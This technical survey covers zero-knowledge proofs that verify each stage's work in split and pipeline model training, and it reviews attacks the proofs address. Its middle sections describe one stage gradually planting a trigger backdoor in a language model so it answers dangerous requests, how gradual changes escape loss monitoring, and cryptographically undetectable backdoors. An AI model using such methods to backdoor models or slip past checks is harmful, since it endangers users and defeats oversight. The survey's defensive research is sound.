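# Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Each Layer's Computation in Distributed Model Training

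## Split-model training and non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs

In split-model training, several participants train one neural network together, each holding and computing only some of its layers. A participant receives numbers from a neighbour, runs its own layers on them and passes the result on. The recipient cannot tell whether the sender did the computation correctly, or at all. The sender could attach a non-interactive zero-knowledge proof, a single message that anyone can check, to show that its output follows from its layers and input without revealing either.

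### One training step

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer combines its input with adjustable numbers called weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. Training repeatedly runs examples through the chain, measures the error with a loss function, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In a split model, each participant runs a stage, which is a group of consecutive layers. A stage outputs an activation and receives back the activation gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to that activation.

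A model with two weights can illustrate the whole training cycle. Ana holds the data and the first stage of the model, and Ben holds the second stage and the correct answers. Ana's input is 2 and her weight is 3, so she sends Ben an activation of 6. Ben's weight is 0.5, so the model's output is 3. The correct answer is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, then the loss and its derivative with respect to the output are both 2.

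Ben works backward. The derivative for his weight is 2 × 6 = 12. The derivative for the activation is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which he sends back to Ana. She multiplies it by her input and gets 2, the derivative for her weight. With a learning rate (which scales the shift) of 0.01, Ben's weight moves from 0.5 to 0.38 and Ana's from 3 to 2.98.

Real stages do the same with long vectors and millions of weights. In *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs*, Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues (2025) write the general two-participant form as ŷ = f_s(f_c(x; w_c); w_s), where the client computes f_c and the server computes f_s. The server returns only the gradient for the activation, and both sides average their weight gradients over a batch of examples before updating their weights.

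In the example, Ana sent Ben the number 6 and Ben sent back 1. The input, the correct answer and both weights were never sent. This protects privacy, but it also means that neither of them can check the other's work. Ben cannot tell whether Ana multiplied a real input by the agreed weight to get 6 or made the number up to save herself the work. If Ben had sent 5 instead of 1, Ana's weight would have gone to 2.90, and she would have had no way to tell that it was wrong.

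"Private" here means only that a participant does not send a value, and others may still infer it. *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier attacks that reconstruct training inputs from gradients in a few iterations. Zero-knowledge proofs leak no additional information, but they do not prevent these attacks because the activations and gradients remain just as informative.

### Three ways to split a model

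Pipeline parallelism is used for models that are too big for one machine. Each node holds some of the layers, and the participants contribute computing power rather than data. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual hybrid, in which several workers serve each stage with the same weights and different batches. In SWARM, a framework for training over the internet, coordinating nodes send each activation to whichever worker at the next stage is available. Dolatabadi and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both assume that only the workers in the middle stages may be dishonest. They assume honest parties run the first and last stages because those stages handle the data and the loss.

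Split learning divides a model at an agreed cut layer so that a client, such as a hospital, can keep its own records. The client runs the first layers and a server runs the deeper ones. With several clients, each trains in turn and then passes its part of the model to the next. Neither side can be assumed honest, because the client may fabricate activations and the server may return wrong gradients or skip updates.

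Split vertical federated learning involves more than two parties, which hold different features of the same people. *ZKSL*, by Zheng, Wei and colleagues, gives the example of a loan. A government body has an applicant's tax and credit record, a bank has the salary and deposits, an insurer has the premium history, and a lending agency knows who failed to repay. Each of the first three turns its records into an embedding, a vector that summarises them, and sends it to the lender. The lender joins or adds the embeddings, runs the remaining layers, computes the loss and returns to each party its slice of the gradient. A dishonest insurer could resend last month's embedding, and a dishonest lender could use the gradients to steer every party's weights.

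All three differ from data parallelism, where every worker holds a full copy of the model and sends a gradient for all its weights. Gradients from honest workers resemble one another, so a server can discard outliers or let the workers outvote a dishonest one. In a single pipeline, a stage gets one activation from one predecessor and has nothing to compare it with, which Lu and colleagues call a "lack of comparable values." Extra pipelines make comparison possible but require more machines, and each copy of a stage still works on different examples. In vertical federated learning, extra machines would not help, because the bank's embedding and the insurer's embedding of the same customer are supposed to differ. Zheng and colleagues conclude that any check there has to address each party's own computation.

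Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* that checking a neighbour's work by repeating it would require the neighbour to hand over its private inputs, which defeats the purpose of splitting the model. Sending and recomputing everything would also be an unbearable load.

### Commitments and proofs

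Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben that her result, 6, is correct. Proving that she knows two numbers whose product is 6 isn't enough, since 6 and 1 would do. Her proof must refer to numbers she has already fixed with a commitment, a short public value that ties her to hidden data so that nobody can change it later. A simple way to make a commitment is to apply a cryptographic hash function to the data and a random number together, then publish the result. The commitment is binding because Ana cannot find other data with the same hash, and hiding because the random number keeps Ben from guessing small values and testing his guesses. Zheng and colleagues use a more flexible kind of commitment, which encodes a list of values as a polynomial and lets the owner later prove the polynomial's value at a chosen point without revealing the rest.

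Ana has published commitments to her weight and her input, and can now claim that the two committed values multiply to 6. She is the prover and Ben is the verifier. The commitments and the 6 are the public part of the statement. The weight, the input and the random numbers used in the commitments are the witness, the private values that make the statement true.

Most proof systems need the statement as an arithmetic circuit, a computation written as additions and multiplications. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form, in which a circuit C takes the public input x and the witness w, and the prover has to show that it knows a w for which C(x, w) = 0. A key-generation algorithm produces a proving key and a verification key for the circuit. The prover makes the proof with the proving key, and anyone can check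 it with the verification key. Checking never requires the witness and usually takes far less computation than proving.

A zero-knowledge proof has to satisfy three conditions.

- **Completeness**: an honest prover with a true statement always convinces the verifier, or fails only with negligible probability.
- **Soundness**: a dishonest prover can get a false statement accepted only with negligible probability.
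- **Zero knowledge**: the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the witness.

Proofs about committed values call for a stronger version of soundness, called knowledge soundness. In many commitment schemes, a given commitment could match almost any value if one had unlimited time to search for the right random number. A proof should therefore show that the prover knows a valid witness, since showing only that one exists means little. Under the formal definition that Alaa and colleagues give, for every efficient prover whose proofs pass, there must be an efficient algorithm that can extract a valid witness from the prover's internal state.

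A proof system is zero-knowledge if a simulator, an algorithm that has no witness, can produce proofs that look just like real ones. A real proof therefore reveals nothing about the witness. This is compatible with soundness because the simulator has an advantage that no real prover may have. In the system of Alaa and colleagues, that advantage is a trapdoor, a secret left over from key generation. Anyone who kept the secret could forge proofs, so Zheng and colleagues rely on a setup ceremony with many contributors, which is safe as long as one of them is honest and destroys their share.

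All of this concerns only the statement being proved, so Ana's proof would be valid even if she had committed to an invented customer record.

### From a dialogue to a single message

Zero-knowledge proofs were originally interactive, and their soundness came from random challenges that the verifier picked after the prover had committed. Suppose the prover has committed to two long vectors and must show that they are equal, such as the activation that one stage sent and the activation that the next stage used. The verifier picks random numbers r₁, r₂ and so on, and uses the commitments to check that the differences between the vectors' entries, weighted by these numbers, sum to zero. If the vectors are equal, the sum is always zero and reveals nothing. If they differ anywhere, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, the sum is zero with probability at most 1/p. Zheng and colleagues prove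 this bound for their own check on embeddings.

The prover has to commit before learning the challenge. Otherwise, a dishonest prover who knew the challenge would be (3, 5) could add 5 to the first entry and subtract 3 from the second, and the errors would cancel because 3 × 5 − 5 × 3 = 0.

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed in 1986 how to keep this order without a second person. The prover hashes the statement and all the commitments made so far with a cryptographic hash function and uses the output as the challenge. Any change to the vectors changes the commitments and therefore the challenge, so the prover cannot fit errors in the vectors to a known challenge. A dishonest prover can still try one false vector after another until a hash happens to give a favorable challenge, but this is not realistic with the primes in common use, which are about 250 bits long. The hash must cover everything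 the prover could adjust. If it leaves out part of the statement, a dishonest prover can compute the challenge first and then choose that part to suit it. The security argument also assumes, without proof, that the hash function behaves as if it were truly random.

Some systems reduce the proof to a single message in another way. Groth16, which Alaa and colleagues use, encodes a secret challenge in the keys so that the prover can compute with it but not read it. Groth16 is a SNARK, meaning its proofs are non-interactive, short and fast to check. A SNARK that also hides the witness is a zk-SNARK.

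Sending the proof as a single message is a large practical gain when participants come and go. An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who chose the challenges, because anyone who reads the transcript later can't rule out that the two parties arranged it between them. If the challenge is derived from a hash, a later reader can recompute the hash and doesn't need to trust anyone. Later readers are normal in pipeline training because nodes drop out, and Dolatabadi and colleagues ran one of their tests on rented machines that the cloud provider could withdraw at any moment. A worker who joins at step 4,000 can check proofs from step 10 even if the workers who made them have left. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), which covers proofs for running finished models, adds that an outsider can settle a dispute without having taken part in the computation.

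### Real numbers as integers

The one-in-p bound holds because the arithmetic is exact. It takes place in a finite field, here the integers from 0 to p − 1 with addition and multiplication modulo p, where every number except zero has a multiplicative inverse. Ordinary training uses floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. The prover therefore first converts real numbers to integers. Alaa and colleagues divide each value by a scale, round down and add an offset. With a scale of 0.001 and no offset, Ben's new weight 0.38 becomes 380 and Ana's activation 6 becomes 6,000. Their product is 2,280,000, which represents 2.28 at a scale of a millionth, and the prover must divide by 1,000 to return to the old scale. Division with a remainder is not a field addition or multiplication, so the prover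 supplies the quotient and remainder as part of the witness and proves that they are consistent with the product. Negative numbers take the upper end of the field (−3 becomes p − 3), and the field must be large enough that no intermediate result wraps around. The proof covers only the integer computation, and does not establish how far it departs from the training that would otherwise have been run.

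### The final-performance check

Nearly everyone judges a training run by a much simpler method, a final-performance check, which tests the loss, accuracy or behaviour of the trained model but not the steps that produced it. Lu and colleagues measure their models by perplexity, which is low when a language model gives high probability to the words that actually follow. Dolatabadi and colleagues report the loss on held-out text at the last training step.

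Peng and colleagues distinguish proofs of training, which certify that the new weights result from the declared procedure on the committed data, from proofs of testing, which certify that a reported score belongs to the committed model and the declared test set. A proof of testing stops a participant from inflating the score, but it checks only final performance, so it cannot show whether Ben sent Ana honest gradients.

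A per-layer proof, at the other extreme, shows that each layer's committed output follows from its committed input and weights at every training step. In the standard experiment of Dolatabadi and colleagues, 128 workers train a model of 0.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, for 5,000 steps. With one forward and one backward pass per worker at each step, that makes 1.28 million stage computations to prove, not counting the weight updates. A final-performance check needs only one evaluation at the end, so the extra computation has to be weighed against what checking each layer adds to that evaluation.

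## Attack experiments: what final performance does and does not reveal

Measuring a finished model's performance exposes some dishonest computation, but not all of it. Several groups have made one participant in a split model misbehave on purpose and then measured the model in the usual way. Heavy, careless damage lowered the score, but participants who wanted the model to keep working on ordinary inputs could hide much more. If the final score exposed every dishonest computation, per-layer proofs would only help identify the participant responsible.

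### Crude corruption

Lu, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, split language models across six machines and fine-tuned them (trained the already trained models further on new text). An attacker took over a middle stage in some training steps. In one set of runs, the stage reversed the sign of the activations it sent forward. In another, it sent back random noise instead of activation gradients. The table gives the perplexity of the resulting models (lower is better).

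| Model and text | Honest | Activations corrupted in 30% of steps | In 70% | Gradients corrupted in 30% of steps | In 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, Wikipedia | 29.8 | 24.8 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 2,128 |
| OPT-350M, paper abstracts | 22.6 | 20.9 | 1,384 | 56.1 | 1,384 |
| OPT-350M, web pages | 41.4 | 38.3 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, Wikipedia | 40.1 | 56.4 | 2,504 | 25.5 | 788 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, paper abstracts | 35.3 | 28.9 | 843 | 23.4 | 275 |
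| GPT-2 1.5B, web pages | 53.4 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

At the higher rate, perplexity rose in all twelve runs, to between 1.8 and 87 times the figure for honest training. (The text of the 2024 position paper reports more than 200 times, but its own table does not support this.) Most of these models are useless, and anyone who tested them would know something had gone wrong.

At the lower rate, seven of the twelve corrupted models had lower perplexity than the honest ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that the honest steps outweighed the corrupted ones, and that the honest models trained so long that they overfitted, meaning they began to memorise their training text. The experiments also left out dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training. The honest baseline was therefore weak, and a better one might have beaten the corrupted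 models. Still, a buyer who saw only the final scores would have picked the GPT-2 trained on false gradients (perplexity 23.4 on abstracts) over the honest one (35.3).

In practice, there is usually no otherwise identical honest run to compare a training run with. A perplexity of 2,000 is obviously bad even without a comparison, but a perplexity of 56 where honest training would have given 40 looks like the result of a poorly chosen learning rate.

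### A backdoor planted from one stage

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a participant controlling a single middle stage can plant one. They split LLaMa-3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model from Meta, into four equal stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The dishonest participant held the second stage. It never saw the prompts or replies as text and could not change the other stages' weights, but it gradually added a prepared change to its own. The change was meant to make the finished model answer dangerous requests whenever the prompt contained the trigger.

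The validation loss, the loss on examples held out of training, stayed almost the same as in honest fine-tuning. Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model dangerous prompts, and a second model classified the replies as safe or unsafe. About 80% of the replies were safe without the trigger and 6% with it. Honest fine-tuning had already left about 20% of replies unsafe, so the trigger accounts for roughly 74 of the 94 percentage points of unsafe replies.

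The change had to be gradual. *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary from Gensyn, the decentralised-computing company where the paper's first two authors work, reports that making the whole change at once caused a huge spike in validation loss at the start. Someone watching the loss throughout the run would have noticed the spike, but a check at the end would miss it. Later safety training also erased the abrupt version, while the gradual version still worked on more than 60% of the dangerous prompts. That safety training used a tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate, so stronger training might have removed more of the backdoor.

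The dishonest stage correctly computed every activation it sent from its altered weights. But the way it changed those weights between steps violated the update relation, which requires new weights to follow from the old ones by the prescribed training rule.

The experiment covers one small model and one fine-tuning dataset, which is weak support for the paper's claim that the attack works "independent of the learned domain or dataset." The attacker also knew the starting weights and exactly which layers it would hold. Ersoy and colleagues reply that open starting weights are the only practical option in decentralised training, and that an attacker could prepare a change for every possible stage with extra work. But the attacker fitted the prepared change to the other stages' initial weights. Those weights would move much further in a long training run from scratch than in fine-tuning, and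 the experiment does not test whether the change would still work there.

### Dishonest servers in split learning

Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) got a very different result in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, which tested whether a dishonest server could plant a backdoor in the whole model, including the clients' layers, while every client stayed honest. The server had generous advantages: it held the correct labels, knew the design of the clients' layers and had similar data of its own. The researchers tried two methods on three image datasets and three small networks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the first method worked on up to 100% of images with the trigger. It mostly failed on images of clothing and small colour photographs, although the best settings reached almost 79%. The second method failed nearly everywhere.

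The two-weight example from the previous section shows why this is hard. The derivative for Ana's weight is the gradient Ben returns multiplied by her own input, and Ben controls only the gradient. Ana never feeds in an image with the trigger, so her layers are not trained to pass it on. Tajalli and colleagues think digits are an exception because the trigger gets through a few layers anyway when the images are so simple. The attack generally did worse when the clients held more layers. The LLaMa experiment probably avoided this obstacle because the first stage of a trained language model already passes on information about every word in the prompt.

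The server interfered with training in all of these runs, but accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to the honest level in most of them, whether or not the backdoor worked. One network, ResNet9, lost accuracy under heavier interference. The clients could therefore infer little from high accuracy about whether the server had sent them honest gradients.

Later work suggests that the failures had more to do with those two methods than with any general protection in split learning. In *Chronic Poisoning*, the server uses the gradients to steer the clients' layers towards a model of its own. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) says this staged approach makes the attack more stable and accurate. In *Dullahan* (2024), the server trains normally and alters its own layers only after training ends. Pu and colleagues report a satisfactory success rate, with accuracy close to the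 baseline. Clients who monitored the gradients would find nothing wrong, because the server computed them correctly. Proofs of every training step would also be valid, and would help only if they also bound the server to use the trained weights afterwards.

### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

These experiments do not show whether a more thorough final test would have found the backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some backdoors it would not. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions, then tests the model on held-out applications. Random tests are weak against rare faults. If a fault affects a fraction q of applications, n random tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 99% when one application in a million is affected and the bank runs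 10,000 tests. A dishonest firm can also make the faulty inputs impossible to find by any practical search.

The first theorem covers a tester who can run the model on any input but cannot look inside it. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most of cryptography needs this assumption, and nobody has proved it. If it holds, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to a model from any training procedure, and no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

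The construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest, and changes its answer only if it is. The key holder can make any loan application trigger the backdoor by adjusting a few insignificant digits. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, so the accuracy stays the same. Someone who read the weights might still notice the signature check, because this construction does not hide it.

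The second theorem gives the tester all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the vectors gᵢ and x. The trainer draws each gᵢ at random, leaves it fixed and learns only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution that hides a secret direction. A small change to the input along that direction flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the sign of the sum and the model's answer. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve these problems, but this too is unproven.

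The dishonest trainer does everything after the random draw honestly. So a proof that the trainer ran the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data would be valid for the backdoored model, unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from.

In both theorems, the dishonest party produces the entire model, whereas a participant in a split model controls only its own stage. The second theorem also covers only a shallow network whose first layer is never trained, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for one other network of this kind. Large models start from random weights, but training then updates all of them. The paper leaves open whether an undetectable backdoor in the starting weights could survive that training.

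*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that backdoors introduced only through false labels in the training data are easier to recover. If a certain number of labelled examples is enough to teach a model the trigger rule, a defender with that many examples can repeat the training and obtain the rule. Experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. The defender must still get examples of triggered inputs, and the result does not cover a trainer who writes the backdoor directly into the weights, as the dishonest stage did in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment. A determined search might still find that backdoor's trigger, which was a single word.

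### From a bad score to a dishonest stage

A performance score is an average over test inputs, so it reveals faults that worsen the model's results on many of them, whatever the cause. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) cites an experiment on photographs in which some clients gave false labels to their training images. Recall, the share of a class's images that the model recognises, fell by 12.58% when a tenth of the clients did this and by up to 47.31% when half did. A per-layer proof can miss such faults, because the clients could have computed every layer correctly. The score does not reveal faults that affect very few test inputs, or occasional corruption that honest training steps repair.

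Even a very bad score does not identify the attacker. Ersoy and colleagues note that falling performance reveals the attack, but "not necessarily the attacker." In the two-weight example, Ana should send 6, and Ben should multiply it by his weight of 0.5 to output 3. If the output is 6 instead, the loss is 12.5, whether Ana sent 12 or Ben used a weight of 1.

Training then spreads the damage to honest participants. Suppose Ana sent 12, but she and Ben otherwise followed the rule. Ben's weight would move from 0.5 to −0.1 instead of the correct 0.38. Ana's would move from 3 to 2.95, close to the correct 2.98, so anyone who inspected the two stages afterwards would suspect Ben.

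The other participants cannot vote on whether a stage's output is correct because, according to Lu and colleagues, most organisers have the resources for only one pipeline. If a stage sends only zeros, the next stage can only compute with them and pass on the result.

Even if each stage repeats its predecessor's computation, as Lu and colleagues propose, an alarm doesn't show which of three stages is at fault. The stage that raised it may have done so falsely, the stage before it may have sent false values, or the stage before that may have sent different values to different recipients. Routing every message through a trusted central server reduces the number of stages that could be at fault to two.

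## Cryptographic analysis: what a layer's proof establishes

If each participant proves its own work, a failed proof identifies its sender, and nobody has to repeat a neighbour's computation. What a valid proof establishes depends on the statement being proved. For example, a proof that 6 is the product of a committed weight and a committed input does not show where the weight came from. Weights change at every training step, so participants have to prove how they changed them as well as how they used them.

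### Four relations for each layer

We number the model's layers from 1 to L. In the forward pass, layer k takes the activation aₖ₋₁ from the layer before it, applies its weights wₖ and outputs aₖ. In the backward pass, it receives gₖ, the derivative of the loss with respect to aₖ. Whoever holds the layer must prove four relations at every step.

| Relation | Any layer | Fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|
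| Forward output | aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁; wₖ) | Z = AW |
| Activation gradient | gₖ₋₁ = (∂fₖ/∂aₖ₋₁)ᵀ gₖ | G_A = G_Z Wᵀ |
| Weight gradient | hₖ = (∂fₖ/∂wₖ)ᵀ gₖ | G_W = Aᵀ G_Z |
| Weight update | new wₖ = wₖ − η hₖ | new W = W − η G_W |

∂fₖ/∂aₖ₋₁ is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and η is the learning rate. In the right-hand column, A holds the layer's inputs, with one row for each example in the batch, and Z is the layer's output. G with a subscript is the derivative of the loss with respect to the quantity in the subscript.

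*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) deals with fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. In its setting, one company proves to a regulator how it trained a whole model, but the algebra of each layer is the same in a split model. The paper prints the weight gradient as G_ZᵀA, which is the transpose of what the update needs. This can be subtracted from W only if W is square, and the subtraction would then change the wrong weights.

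Between these layers, the network applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The backward pass sets the gradient to zero at the same positions, so the forward and backward proofs must use the same signs. The holder of the last layer also proves that it computed the derivative of the loss correctly. For half the squared error, this derivative is Z − Y, where Y holds the correct answers. Sun and colleagues call the correctness of all these operations "both necessary and sufficient" for correct training.

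The first layer has no earlier layer to pass a gradient to, so its holder proves three relations instead of four. The last layer's holder proves five because of the loss. A training step through L layers therefore requires proving 4L relations, not counting those for ReLU.

Large models rarely use the plain update in the table. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule as θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, ∇L, ηₜ, sₜ), where θ is all the weights and s is the optimiser's state. AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients in this state. The update relation has to cover the new state as well as the new weights, because otherwise a participant could invent a gradient history that leads to the weights it wants.

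### How commitments join the proofs

A participant could still use one weight in the forward pass and another in the update, and prove each relation separately. To rule this out, the verifier checks that the proofs refer to the same commitments:

- **From layer to layer, forward:** the output commitment of layer k must equal the input commitment of layer k + 1.
- **From layer to layer, backward:** the commitment to the gradient that layer k + 1 returns must equal the one that layer k uses.
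- **Within a layer:** all four relations must refer to the same input and the same old weights.
- **From step to step:** the commitment to the new weights must equal the weight commitment at the next step. The same goes for the optimiser's state.

Zheng and colleagues compare the commitments of adjacent layers in this way.

Two participants can use the same commitment in their proofs only if both know the committed value and the random number used to commit to it. Ana therefore sends Ben the activation 6 and its random number. She keeps her input, her weight and the random numbers she used to commit to them private.

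A public commitment also stops a stage from sending different values to different recipients, which was one of the ambiguities in Lu and colleagues' recomputation scheme. Each recipient compares what it received with the same commitment. The insurer that resends last month's embedding also fails verification, even if it attaches last month's valid proof, because that proof refers to an old weight commitment.

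In the hybrid pipelines that Dolatabadi and colleagues describe, several workers hold the same stage and process different batches. The update relation must then use their combined gradient and refer to every worker's gradient commitment. Some commitments, such as the Pedersen commitments on which Sun and colleagues build, make this easy because anyone can multiply the commitments to two gradients to get a commitment to their sum.

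Sun and colleagues point out that participants can prove the layers and steps in any order once they have committed to the old weights, the new weights and the gradients. A participant could prove step 40 before step 10. But if the proof for step 10 never arrives, the later proofs show only that training continued correctly from weights of unknown origin.

### A stage that alters its own weights

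Ana and Ben's model shows what each relation contributes. Ana computes z = w₁x and Ben computes y = w₂z with the same numbers as before (x = 2, w₁ = 3, w₂ = 0.5 and a correct answer of 1), except that the learning rate is now 0.1. If both are honest, they prove these statements:

| Relation | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Forward output | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 |
| Derivative of the loss | | 3 − 1 = 2 |
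| Activation gradient | | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Weight gradient | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Weight update | 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.8 | 0.5 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.7 |

Suppose Ana commits to a new weight of 2.9 instead of 2.8. At the next step, she gets the same input and sends Ben 5.8. Her forward proof is valid because 2.9 × 2 = 5.8 and 2.9 is the weight in her latest commitment. If she follows the rule from then on, all her later proofs are valid too. The only false statement in the run is her weight update, 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.9.

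Ben could not tell from the loss. At the second step it is 12.1 if Ana is honest and 12.8 if she is not. (The learning rate is far too high for such a small model, so the loss rises from 2 either way.)

Ana could try to make 2.9 look right by lying about something else, but each lie fails another check:

| Ana's extra lie | Why 2.9 would follow | What exposes the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Her weight gradient was 1 | 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.9 | The weight gradient relation gives 1 × 2 = 2 |
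| Ben returned a gradient of 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1, then as above | Ben's commitment contains 1 |
| Her input was 1 | 1 × 1 = 1, then as above | Her forward proof used the commitment to 2 |
| Her old weight was 3.1 | 3.1 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 | Her forward proof used the commitment to 3 |

Checking only inputs and outputs would therefore miss a stage that alters its own weights, even if the check covered every layer at every step. Adding a commitment to the weights would not be enough, because it fixes which weights Ana used but not how she arrived at them. The dishonest stage in Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor experiment altered its weights in this way.

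An update proof must also refer to the participant's data, because Ana's weight gradient depends on both her input and the gradient that Ben returns. In the pseudocode of Zheng and colleagues, a client's update proof refers to its old and new weights and the gradient it received, but not to its data. Their measurements include a separate backward proof for each client, so the implementation may well cover the missing step.

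The recomputation scheme of Lu and colleagues detects altered weights without cryptography. A stage's successor holds a copy of the stage, and if the stage's weights were altered, its outputs would no longer match the copy's. Because the successor holds this copy, the stage's weights are no longer private.

### From single proofs to a whole run

An argument by induction can show that every lie fails, not just the four already considered. It assumes that all proofs pass, that all commitments match where they should, and, for now, that nobody has forged a proof or opened a commitment to two different values. A value is correct if it results from applying the declared rule, in the agreed integer arithmetic, to the committed starting weights and data.

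1. The starting weights are correct by definition.
2. Suppose the weights at step t are correct. The input to layer 1 is the committed batch, so the forward relation makes its output correct. Layer 2 has to use the same commitment, which can contain only that output, so its own output is correct too. The same argument carries through to layer L.
3. The loss relation makes the gradient at the last layer correct. The activation gradient relation carries this back through the layers, and the weight gradient relation then makes every weight gradient correct.
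4. The update relation makes the new weights correct, and step t + 1 has to start from them.

The final weights are therefore the ones an honest run would have produced. This argument relies on knowledge soundness and binding commitments, which force two provers who refer to the same commitment to use the same values.

If everyone trusts the first and last stages, as Lu and colleagues do, only the middle stages need to supply proofs. But if an untrusted stage supplies none, its neighbours' proofs show only that they correctly processed whatever it sent them.

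Forgery is very unlikely rather than impossible. Suppose an attacker can forge any one proof with probability at most ε, and can open at least one of the run's commitments in two ways with probability at most β. For T steps through L layers,

P(an incorrect run passes) ≤ 4LTε + β.

This is a union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. In the standard experiment of Dolatabadi and colleagues, the workers would each prove about four statements per step, or 2.56 million in total. If ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the proofs contribute about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ to the bound. If ε were one in a million, they would contribute 2.56, which would make the bound useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

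Zheng and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for their own protocol. Sun and colleagues prove that an incorrect computation anywhere in the run passes with negligible probability if the verifier follows the protocol and the run is not astronomically long.

### What a complete set of proofs leaves open

The induction shows that participants applied the declared rule to the committed data, but not that the data are true or that the rule is good. It does not cover what participants do outside the proved computation.

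Zheng and colleagues leave the problem of invented data to outside safeguards, such as audited data pipelines. Alternatively, the source could sign each record. For example, a laboratory could sign its test results, and a hospital could then prove, without revealing the records, that every record in its commitment carries a valid signature. This would rule out invented results, but the hospital could still poison the model by leaving out genuine ones. To prevent that, the laboratory would also have to publish a commitment to the complete list of results.

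Wrong labels are especially effective because one participant often holds all of them. If Ben commits to 5 as the correct answer instead of 1, the derivative of the loss becomes −2. The new weights are then 3.2 and 1.7 instead of 2.8 and −0.7, and every relation still holds. The commitment only stops him from changing the answer later. For loans, a credit bureau could sign a record of who repaid. If a label is a matter of judgment, several annotators could commit to their answers before seeing one another's, and the training rule could use the majority answer.

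A participant can also do harm by choosing which true examples to use and when. In the protocol of Zheng and colleagues, each party draws its own batches, and the security definition treats a result as valid if some choice of local randomness could have produced it. The proofs would therefore pass even if a party kept picking examples that pushed the model in the direction that party wanted. A public random seed could determine every batch instead, and participants would prove that they used the selected examples.

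Nobody should know the seed before the data commitments are final. It could come from an outside source that publishes random numbers at a fixed time. If the seed were a hash of the commitments, a participant could keep committing to the same data with new random numbers until it got a seed it wanted. The same seed could determine the starting weights and any later random draws, which would prevent a participant from hiding a backdoor in an initial random draw, as Goldwasser and colleagues did. If the starting weights have to stay private, a participant can combine the public seed with a secret number it committed to beforehand.

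The training rule may be harmful. If the declared loss rewards the model for rejecting applicants from one district, participants can follow the rule and prove that they did. The rule is part of the public statement, so others can inspect it before training, but its effects may be hard to predict. Someone should therefore also test the trained model.

Liang and colleagues designed a protocol for such a test. The auditor first chooses a measure and a range of acceptable values. The measure could be the ordinary loss, the difference in loss between two groups, or the loss on examples where the model should refuse a request. The trainer then commits to the final weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this commitment, so the trainer cannot fit the weights to them. The trainer proves what value the committed model attains on those texts.

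This proof covers only the forward pass, so it complements the four relations but cannot replace them. It can also miss a backdoor if the auditor does not think of the trigger. The protocol has a single trainer who holds all the weights. In a split model, each participant would have to prove its own forward pass on the auditor's texts, and the commitments between layers would have to match in the same way. Whoever runs the model later would also have to prove that it uses the committed weights, or a dishonest server could swap its layers after the test.

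A proof cannot force a participant to continue. When verification fails in the protocol of Zheng and colleagues, the model stays as it was before the round, so one party can stall training by sending invalid proofs or none. It could also drop out only when it dislikes a batch, regaining some of the control over batches that the public seed removed. The group could insist on repeating the same batch, set deadlines, and take deposits that parties lose if they miss a deadline. A replacement would need the stage's latest weights and the random numbers used to commit to them. Where several workers share a pipeline stage, another worker can supply these. In the loan example, nobody could replace the bank because nobody else has its records.

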